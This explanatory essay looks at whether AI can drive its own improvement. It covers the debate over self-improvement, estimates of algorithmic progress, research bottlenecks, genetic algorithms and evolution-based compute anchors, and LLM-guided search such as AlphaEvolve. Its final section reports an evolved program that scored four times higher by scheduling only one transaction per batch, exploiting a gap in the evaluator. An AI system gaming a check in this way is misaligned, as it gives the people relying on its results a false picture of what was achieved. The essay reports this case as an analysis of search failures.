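For decades, many researchers would have said that machines could not take over this work because self-improving programs always stop improving eventually. Hall reports that they used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit. Turing had raised the question in 1950, with the same comparison to a nuclear reactor that Yudkowsky later made. He thought most people have, on average, less than one idea in response to each idea they receive, and he asked whether a machine could be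 made "supercritical", so that its ideas would keep multiplying.

Attempts to build self-improving AI had a discouraging record up to 2007. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name. Hall found that some of the programs that followed learned from experience, but only within an area their makers had marked out, while others were general but gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. Lenat's AM and EURISKO came closest to self-improvement, but both stalled. Research on programs that write other programs was active until the early 1980s but had nearly disappeared by 2007.

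Two further arguments supported the dictum. First, chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, so learning ability can evidently be limited. Second, every learner needs built-in assumptions. Stronger assumptions let it learn faster, but they narrow what it can learn and make it more likely to get stuck.

Hall accepted the record but rejected the conclusion that self-improvement must eventually stall. Evolution also searches for improvements and builds on them, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. His main example was science. A single scientist can get stuck in bad assumptions and eventually dies, but a community tries many sets of assumptions and keeps those that fit. Science has shown no upper limit so far, and people who could build one machine as intelligent as a person could build a community of them. Hall concluded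 that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only with many AIs at the level of research scientists, so it would start later and go more slowly than some writers feared.

"No limit so far" is itself an extrapolation, much like the one Hall criticized. Hall also wrongly expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. His reason was that automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of the field, but it has since become one of the most developed.

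Skeptics now defend narrower forms of the dictum, which Chen and colleagues summarize as three claims: self-training without an outside signal degrades, limits on computing and physics may prevent runaway growth even with such a signal, and AI lacks research taste, the skill of choosing problems worth solving. They made the last judgment in July 2026, and new models could overturn it more easily than the other two. They also stress that none of these results limits what AI can achieve when people direct its improvement, which they think may be how the leading companies already work.

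The discussion has also widened beyond the single program that Hall's predecessors had in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improving system may consist of AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centers, and that a growing share of work done by AI does not prove that each gain leads to the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says weak loops of this kind are arguably already running, and cites AlphaEvolve, in which a language model guides a search for better algorithms. But it says these loops may stall if people cannot scale up reliable ways of judging the results fast enough, or if the resources needed for each further gain grow too quickly.

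*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) turns Turing's question into a model of the whole development process. Three quantities determine whether progress sustains itself: how much of each gain in AI ability comes back as faster research, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how long the return takes. Suppose a better AI could speed up research by 20 percent, but half of that gain is lost because some of its ideas fail in testing or never make it into the next model. If the next advance is 15 percent harder, the remaining 10 percent is not enough to offset this, and progress slows. If nine-tenths of the gain came through, the resulting 18 percent would be enough. In this model, a program's self-improvement can stall, and whether it does depends partly on the people and tests around the program.

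## How fast have human researchers improved AI?

Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the compute needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed accuracy by a factor of 44. Researchers call it algorithmic progress when better methods reach the same performance with less compute. People made most of this progress with little help from AI, so anyone who claims that human researchers are too slow has to account for it.

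A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same result. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the idea in a November 2026 video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed. If a company needs 100 units of compute to train a model of a certain intelligence, a 4x multiplier lets it train the same model with 25. It can also use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have taken 400. Researchers call the 400 units effective compute, which is the physical compute times the multiplier.

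### Working out a rate

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how far the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks. AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the photographs in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until each one matched this accuracy, and counted the arithmetic operations. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/22 as many passes through the training photographs and half as many operations per pass, so it took 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet.

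A ratio like this becomes a yearly rate when it is spread evenly over the years between the two models:

yearly rate = (old compute ÷ new compute)^(1 ÷ years)

EfficientNet matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute seven years later. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 per year (44^(1/7)), halving roughly every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months. Moore's law, under which the density of computer chips doubles about every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. Translation programs improved faster. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the transformer beat an earlier design with 61 times less compute three years later, an improvement of about 3.9 times per year (61^(1/3)).

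These rates depend on details that have little to do with good ideas. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through its photographs but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. Had its makers stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. Pairs of models released close together give absurd results. Epoch AI's February 2026 overview, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Annualizing that fivefold gain gives 5^12, or 244 million times a year.

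### Estimates for language models

Few language models have exactly the same score, so researchers often fit a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on standard texts. They started from the known pattern that the loss L falls as the number of weights N and the amount of training text D grow. Then they assumed that better methods act as if N and D were growing by a constant percentage every year t:

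L = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

The fit gives the constants and the speeds of progress, a and b. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two kinds of gain multiply. For example, if better methods doubled the effective size of a model every 12 months and its effective data every 24, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. Ho and colleagues also estimated a doubling time of about 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14. Doubling every 8 months is a little under 3x a year.

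Newer estimates range from about the same to far higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, though this reflects the cost of using a model, not training it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures ability across many tests, and Epoch AI lists its main result as 6x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The highest figure is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which counts only the models that used the least compute so far to reach each level of ability.

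| Source | What it covers | Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Training later networks to the same accuracy | 1.7x | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | Just under 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | Prices, less the effect of hardware | 3x | – |
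| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | Fitted formula | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | All training | Best guess from the evidence | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Matching a level already reached | Least compute for each level | 60x | – |

Epoch AI acknowledges in its overview that this evidence is weak. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. Ho's formula assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated rate of progress by up to a factor of nine. The estimates also mostly leave out later training on example answers and rewards, which has mattered a great deal since 2024.

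Comparing two models trained with similar compute needs fewer assumptions. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on a broad multiple-choice exam. That works out to an improvement of 2x to 5x a year. Severalfold improvement a year seems a safe reading of the evidence, and it is fast compared with most technologies.

### Compute, data and ideas

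A better model can come from better methods or from more compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023, better methods improved models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while the physical compute in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for a little under two-thirds of the combined gain. Compute has kept growing since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

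"Better methods" also includes better data. Epoch AI notes that if efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2 from 2019, although the two networks do not look that different. To test the role of data, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Using newer text was equivalent to having 12.0x more compute, and using newer recipes was equivalent to having 3.7x more. Text collections had grown from pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked to scrapes of the whole web that a program filters for usefulness. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had argued much the same, though he saw signs that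 network designs were starting to matter more again.

Patel and Han found a joint gain of only 1.57x a year. They warn against concluding that work on network design hardly mattered. Much of that work went into keeping training stable as models grew and spread over thousands of chips, which made more compute usable. A multiplier measured on small models does not include this benefit.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats an improvement's compute multiplier as a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some performance, the new one needs C/f(C). For some improvements, f is about the same at every scale. For others, it grows with C, so they save little compute in a small experiment and a great deal in a large one.

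Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with and without the main improvements since 2012. The transformer had the largest effect. It was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolated their results to the compute that developers were using in 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360x. Switching to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed 3.7, and everything else they included contributed about 2.6. The first two changes account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

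If this is right, researchers had few large ideas in a decade, and the gains from those ideas grew as developers spent more on compute. Progress would slow if compute stopped growing, however clever the researchers were. The measured rate of progress would also depend on the baseline. A recent kind of transformer that uses only part of its weights for each token appears to improve by 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM as developers scale it up. Relative to an ordinary transformer, its advantage stays at 2x, so it appears not to improve at all.

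Their experiments also bear on Brown's claim that multipliers stack. The gains from the individual changes multiply to 21.7x, but the changes together gave 7.9x.

The main weakness of this work is the extrapolation. The networks had fewer than 30 million weights, and Epoch AI calls it heroic to project the results to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Still, the best evidence suggests that researchers' methods and growing budgets worked together, and that neither would have achieved nearly as much alone.

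### More researchers, each finding less

The number of people working on AI has grown quickly too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined what usually happens when an industry hires more researchers. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × productivity of each researcher

Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling everywhere they looked. Their best-known case is computer chips. Doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since density has grown at a roughly steady rate, each researcher's productivity must have fallen to about 1/18 of its earlier level, a decline of 7 percent a year (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to Warsh's summary in *The great productivity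 stagnation*.

Productivity per employee also appears to be falling in AI. Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4x a year since late 2022. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress up to 2023. If the pace has held steady since then while staff grew that fast, productivity per employee has more than halved every year, a much faster decline than the 7 percent a year for chips.

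Much of that steep fall reflects how fast the companies hired. A fairer comparison is the improvement from each doubling of research effort. Tadepalli's central estimate for AI is a 2.1x gain in efficiency, with a range from about 1.4x to 5.7x. The number of chip researchers grew 7 percent a year, doubling in ten years. Chip density doubled five times in ten years, a gain of 32x, so AI's gain per doubling of research effort is still smaller. Tadepalli's explanation is that each idea can be found only once, and researchers have already used some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicated pages from training text.

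Staff totals probably overstate the decline in AI research productivity. Epoch AI found that sales is the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than total staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers. Without those figures, the exact size of the decline is unknown, but only a very large error could mean that productivity actually rose.

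### What holds people back

The best-documented limit on human researchers is compute for testing ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about 10 percent of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies. Epoch AI also reports that compute for all uses makes up 54 to 62 percent of costs at three AI companies, while staff make up less than 25 percent.

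It is unclear whether more researchers could make up for less compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) covers four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, researchers and compute can easily replace each other, but when the model accounts for the growing size of useful experiments, they cannot do so at all.

Researchers also have to wait for experiments, because some ideas can be judged only at full size. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small experiments can also make a good idea look worse than it is. In 2020 an influential study advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. Its experiments were too small to reveal the mistake, and developers who followed the advice wasted compute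 for two years, until a 2022 study with larger experiments corrected it. Thinking faster would not have settled the matter without the larger runs.

Skilled people are scarce. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rough figure of 50,000 AI researchers worldwide. A company that started with 1,000 researchers and increased that number 2.3x a year would employ all of them in under five years. Adding researchers also speeds up progress less than proportionally, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. *GATE* cites an estimate from the chess program Stockfish which implies that doubling the number of contributors speeds up progress by only about a third.

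Researchers' working hours also limit progress. Brown said that adapting Anthropic's software to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months, and that an AI model recently did it in three days. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed a very large piece of work on about 2 percent of working days in the spring of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. If output rose that much once AI took over some of the labor, then a shortage of labor was limiting it, at least in engineering. This doesn't show that more hours would have produced better research ideas.

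Anthropic worries about a bottleneck in reviewing code that AI writes, but there is less evidence that review slowed people down when they wrote everything themselves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking the work takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network.

### Which years count as human-only?

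Anthropic's staff wrote their own code until 2023, so estimates that stop by then, including those by Hernandez and Brown, Ho and colleagues, and Gundlach and colleagues, describe what people did without AI agents. Research was close to human-only in 2024 and mixed in 2025, and by 2026 it was no longer human-only. The median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid coding-agent time in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August, according to a chart that Willison reproduced. Estimates that run up to the present therefore include AI-assisted work. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, about 2.5x a year, but AI agents surely contributed to some of the later gains.

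AI also contributed in the earlier years through methods that didn't involve agents, such as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of the larger model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. Hernandez and Brown also credit part of the 44x gain they measured to automatic search for network structures. EfficientNet, the last model in their record, came from such a search.

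## Can genetic algorithms and other automatic search do the designing?

The kind of automatic search that produced EfficientNet tries many candidate designs and keeps the best. People who think human researchers are too slow often want it to do all the designing. A search program can work without a theory of intelligence, but it needs candidate designs, a way to score them and enough compute to keep going.

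### A genetic algorithm on paper

A genetic algorithm is automatic search modeled on evolution. As Tyler explains in *Intelligent design vs random mutations*, the transcript of a talk, it relies on random mutation, recombination and selection:

1. The program writes each candidate as a list of numbers or choices and makes up the first few at random.
2. A fitness function gives each candidate a score.
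3. The program keeps the highest scorers as parents and discards the rest.
4. It makes children by combining parts of two parents (recombination) and changing an entry here and there at random (mutation).
5. It scores the children, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the program has to choose a neural network's number of layers and its width, the size of each layer in hundreds of units. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the score is 200 − (layers − 12)² − (width − 9)². The program doesn't know this formula, so it can only submit a design and get a score back, much as researchers have to train a network to learn how good it is. It starts with four random designs. In each round, it keeps the best two of the four and adds two children.

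| Generation | Design | Layers | Width | Where it came from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 4 | 10 | Random | 135 |
| Start | B | 10 | 16 | Random | 147 |
| Start | C | 18 | 3 | Random | 128 |
| Start | D | 2 | 17 | Random | 36 |
| 1 | E | 9 | 10 | B's layers and A's width, then layers 10 → 9 | 190 |
| 1 | F | 4 | 14 | A's layers and B's width, then width 16 → 14 | 111 |
| 2 | G | 11 | 16 | E's layers and B's width, then layers 9 → 11 | 150 |
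| 2 | H | 10 | 9 | B's layers and E's width, then width 10 → 9 | 196 |

The best score rose from 147 to 190 to 196, out of a possible 200, in eight tests. B had nearly the right number of layers and A nearly the right width, and recombination combined them. Mutation was less reliable, since without it E would have kept its ten layers and scored 195.

### What the tests cost

A more realistic search might use 100 candidates and 50 generations, or 5,000 tests. If each test is a $1,000 training run, the search costs $5 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. At $100 million per run, it costs $500 billion, about a hundred times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

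The search is also slow. The program can train all the candidates in one generation at the same time, but it needs their scores before it can start the next generation. If a training run takes two months, 50 generations take more than eight years, however many chips the company owns.

Researchers therefore search with small networks and short training runs, then use the winning design at full size. This assumes that results from small tests hold at full size. Small tests would understate the value of an idea like the transformer, whose advantage grows with the compute spent on training.

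Random trial is also an inefficient way to set a network's weights. A genetic algorithm working on Llama 3.1 would get one score for each test of all 405 billion weights. Gradient descent finds the slope of the loss for every weight at once, using a few times the compute needed to run the network. But it needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. That rules it out for deciding whether to add a layer or how to rewrite a line of the training program, which are the choices researchers want to leave to search.

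### The argument from evolution

The best reason to expect search to produce a mind is that evolution produced human beings without a plan or any understanding of intelligence. Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both argued from this that engineers should be able to do the same before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two claims in this argument. One is that the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will solve it somehow. The other is that engineers could produce a similar result by running genetic algorithms on fast enough computers. Only the second claim supports giving the design work to search, and only if engineers have enough computing power.

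Both claims assume that human intelligence was not a fluke, and our own existence is poor evidence for that. Even if evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as we do. This is an observation selection effect, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for it.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. One approach treats you as a random member of the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in one of those rooms, and after tails only 1 percent are, so heads is 100 times as likely. The rival approach also counts your existence as evidence for tails, because tails creates 100 times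 as many people. The two effects cancel out, so heads and tails are equally likely.

Anyone who takes the rival approach should be nearly certain that intelligence evolves easily, since easy evolution produces far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to settling a question about biology this way. Anyone who takes the random-member approach needs other evidence, and there is some:

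- Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning and tool use. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so evolution got from there to clever animals several times. It could still have been very lucky in producing that ancestor's nervous system.
- Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years. If human intelligence had needed a long series of wildly improbable steps, the few planets that completed the series would mostly have done so shortly before time ran out. The time left over suggests fewer than about eight such steps, with at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

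This makes it less likely that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, though it leaves room for some luck early on.

### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insect neurons in the world at about 10^24 and allow ten times as many, 10^25, for all animals together. A computer that simulated a billion years of this in one year would have to run 10^9 times faster than life. With the most detailed models of a neuron, which take about 10^10 operations per second, the total is

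10^25 neurons × 10^9 × 10^10 = 10^44 operations per second

The low end of their range is 10^31, although the simplest neuron models they mention give about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. Computers would have needed another century of improvement at the rate of the time to reach even the low end of the range.

An engineer could do better than nature by skipping what has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the endless race between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also didn't select specifically for intelligence, which uses an animal's energy and slows its growth. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no good way to choose between these numbers. They doubted that this reduction would be enough.

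Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a simpler estimate. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much compute it would take to train AI that could transform the economy. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does some 10^4 operations per second, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at a time. Together they did 10^25 operations per second, and they kept it up for about 10^16 seconds:

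10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, they give totals of roughly 10^38 to 10^51. Cotra's estimate falls near the lower end.

She gave only a 10 percent chance that training would need about this amount, and another 10 percent that it would need more. Her main reason for expecting less was the record of machine learning. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 operations, equivalent to less than a second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which resembled tiny jellyfish.

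According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, GPT-3 also took about 10^23 operations in 2020, and the compute available for training has since grown about 3.6x a year. Closing a gap of 18 factors of ten at that pace would take 32 years, until the early 2050s, and spending could hardly keep up for that long. Better methods have added about another 3x a year, far more than the 1.3x or so that Cotra allowed for. But most of these methods improve gradient descent and wouldn't much reduce the compute needed to rerun evolution.

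Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same history. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. In his explanation, natural selection is slower because it began by accident and has hardly improved its own procedure since, with sexual reproduction as a rare exception. On this view, evolution shows that a very poor designer can succeed if it has enough time, but that isn't a reason to use one.

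The comparison favors the programmer a little, because the programmer spends the afternoon on a kind of machine that people already know how to build, while nobody can yet design a brain. But engineers' experience with genetic algorithms mostly supports Yudkowsky. Tyler describes them as something to try in the rare cases where people know little about a problem except how to score a solution. He also notes that an intelligent designer can always run a genetic algorithm when it suits the problem, so random search is better only when thinking takes more effort than running extra tests.

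### Who would write the learning algorithm?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people will probably write the learning algorithm themselves. If they followed evolution instead, engineers would use automatic search to find the algorithm and then let it learn about the world, as natural selection produced brains that learn from experience.

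His main argument is that automatic design suits some programs better than others. It suits a program that recognizes trucks in photographs. Such a program runs in a fraction of a second, so a computer can test it millions of times, and it has to capture so many details of shape and color that nobody could write it by hand. Automatic design suits a learning algorithm poorly, because the algorithm can run for weeks on a supercomputer and works by a few general principles, such as gradient descent or the rule of thumb that things seen once are likely to turn up again.

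Byrnes then imagines a search for a learning algorithm that starts each trial from nothing. Every trial would have to last until the candidate had learned enough about the world to be judged, perhaps for months. After years, the search would have a few dozen results, enough to tune some settings in an algorithm that people wrote but far too few to invent one. Any team would instead look at each result as it came in, form a theory about what went wrong and change the code.

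He also expects an algorithm found by search to run slowly. If it needed to sort a list and the programmers didn't know that, it would have to sort by multiplying matrices, because that is what the surrounding network does. An engineer who knew it needed to sort would use the chip's instructions for comparing numbers, which could be orders of magnitude faster.

Byrnes thought his case was weakest against the possibility that training might produce a system that already knows a great deal and can keep learning without further changes to its weights. He considered this unlikely, but language models have since moved some way toward it, because a frozen model can pick up new facts and methods during a long task. People wrote the programs that train these models, however, so his forecast about who writes the learning algorithm has held so far.

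### Searching for network structures and learning rules

Researchers have used search for progressively harder design jobs, beginning with the structure of the network. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others. They trained 12,800 of these designs on a standard set of small photographs, using 800 graphics chips. The best got 3.65 percent of the test photographs wrong, only slightly better than the 3.74 percent for a similar human design.

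Other groups soon cut the computation needed for this kind of search by a factor of about a thousand by letting candidates share weights instead of training each one from scratch. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random, with the same weight sharing. On the same photographs, random picking reached an error of 2.85 percent, compared with 2.76 percent reported for a leading search method. On a language test it did slightly better than the leading methods. The main reason seems to be that people had already limited the search to arrangements of parts that worked well, so almost any choice was a good one. People had narrowed EfficientNet's search in a similar way. Byrnes would call all of this tuning, since people wrote the algorithm and could read every setting that the search changed.

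In 2020 AutoML-Zero, another Google project, removed most of that help. Its candidates were whole learning programs that began empty, and mutations added, removed or altered single lines of basic mathematics. *MadEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for evolving algorithms in cosmology, credits it with rediscovering gradient descent from scratch. AutoML-Zero mostly found things people had known for years. Its best program was 84.1 percent accurate at telling two kinds of tiny image apart, compared with 82.2 percent for a basic two-layer network designed by people. The search space was so large that a good program could be as rare as one in a trillion. The search was possible only because each test was so small that a single processor core could run thousands every second.

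The strongest result so far is in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. A reinforcement learning rule determines how an agent changes after it receives a reward, and people had written all the successful ones. DeepMind replaced the rule with a second neural network. Many copies of an agent played 57 Atari games, and the second network determined their updates. The training program then traced backward through those updates, as MAML does, to find how to change the second network so that the agents would score higher. After less than three days on about a thousand chip cores, the learned rule beat the best human-written ones on those games, and it also did well on games that weren't used to find it.

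This goes against the pattern Byrnes relied on, in which people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. It also avoids his objection about long trials, because the program adjusted the rule while the agents were still learning. But the program used gradients rather than random mutation, and people chose the games, the scores, the agents' network and the kind of information the rule could use.

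### Language models as a source of changes

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) kept the evolutionary loop but had a language model write the changes. The cap set problem asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the previous best had 496.

AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), FunSearch changed short fragments of code, while AlphaEvolve changes whole codebases in several programming languages and can pursue several goals at once. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) divides the system into a generator and an evaluator. The generator is a language model that writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator is the fitness function. The system adds the programs that score well to its collection,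 which it deliberately keeps varied so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

A language model needs far fewer tests than random mutation because most of its changes make sense. Suppose a program has 2,000 tokens and each could change to any of 1,000 others. That gives 2 million possible single changes, most of which would break the program. If 20 of them would improve it, random mutation needs about 100,000 tests to find one. A model that suggests a good change once in 50 tries needs about 50. A model trained on a great deal of code can also make several matching changes at once, which random mutation has almost no chance of doing. FunSearch worked through millions of proposals from a fairly small model. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and can manage with thousands, so its tests can take hours.

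Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign tasks to computers in Google's data centers, which recovers about 0.7 percent of the company's compute. It also made one important piece of the code that trains Gemini, Google's main model, 23 percent faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, so that piece must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. A 1 percent saving is worth $1 million on a $100 million run, but it is small next to the severalfold yearly gains in training efficiency that researchers achieved in other ways.

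The 2026 results cover more ground. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a summary of the system's first year, gives these examples:

- Google's next generation of AI chips includes a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed.
- In two days it found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep close at hand, work that had previously taken people months.
- The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the model also got better.
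- In a method for planning the flow of power through electricity grids, the share of problems for which a neural network found a workable answer rose from 14 to over 88 percent.

How impressive a gain is depends partly on how well people had tuned the original. Doubling the speed of one company's training code may be due as much to inefficiencies in the old code as to the search. Google had already put a lot of engineering into its chips, so the circuit is stronger evidence.

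### Does the evolution add much?

These results show that a language model and a search loop together can improve on human designs in some areas, but not how much the evolutionary part contributes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing three evolutionary systems with the simplest alternative, giving the model the task description thousands of times and keeping the best answer.

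Researchers usually compare evolution with fresh attempts by giving each the same number of attempts. That favors evolution, because each evolutionary attempt uses more tokens to include the current program and some earlier ones in the prompt. Oved and colleagues at IBM found that an evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while a fresh one used 4,000 to 6,000. They ran each system 40 times on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run, and then repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens.

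| Task | Cost of an evolutionary attempt, relative to a fresh one | Evolution's lead, equal attempts | Evolution's lead, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 6.0x | 31–33% | 23–28% |
| Packing circles into a square | 4.6x | 2–4% | 1–4% |
| Copying data between cloud regions | 5.8x | 2–6% | −1 to 5% |
| Ordering database transactions | 7.2x | 3–4% | 2–4% |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 4.8x | 0% | 0% |

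Evolution had a clear advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Good arrangements can keep improving through a long series of small edits. On the other tasks, a program the model wrote from scratch was nearly as good.

The comparison probably understates what evolution can do, because the evolutionary runs were still improving at the end, when repeated sampling had mostly stopped. Oved and colleagues also used one small model, GPT-5 mini, for most of the work, and the size of the gap changed with the model. Still, the result resembles the one for network structures, where random picking did well because people had already narrowed the options, as the language model does here. On most of these tasks, the model does the designing and the genetic algorithm helps a little.

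One advantage of evolution is that it can use many computers at once. *The Little Scientist* contrasts it with an agent that has to go one step at a time, because it uses the result of testing each hypothesis to choose the next. A company with many idle chips and little time might prefer evolution even if it wastes tokens.

### What people still supply

AlphaEvolve needs a good deal of human preparation. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first writes instructions for the task, starting code and an evaluator to score the results. The instructions and starting code largely define the space of designs it searches, as the choice of building blocks did in architecture search.

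People rarely get the constraints and scoring rules right at the start. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, the experts worked for many months to discover which ones led it to valid answers. They often learned what they should have asked for by seeing its results.

Someone also has to set the budget and decide how to divide it among runs, and these choices can change which method looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same IBM group compared the three evolutionary systems at different budgets. On the data-copying task, EvoX came last when each system had a single run and first when each had 40. Some systems did better with a few long runs and others with many short ones, and the group found no way to predict which without trying both.

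### When the fitness function is wrong

A search keeps whatever scores highest, including designs that score well for the wrong reason. In the transaction-ordering task, the evaluator gave each program a score of 1,000,000 ÷ (1 + T), where T is the total time its schedules took to finish. A valid program with a T of 227 scored 4,386. A program from another system, AdaEvolve, got T down to 46 by scheduling only one transaction from each batch of 100. It scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. The evaluator checked that each schedule put its transactions in a proper order, but not that it included all 100.

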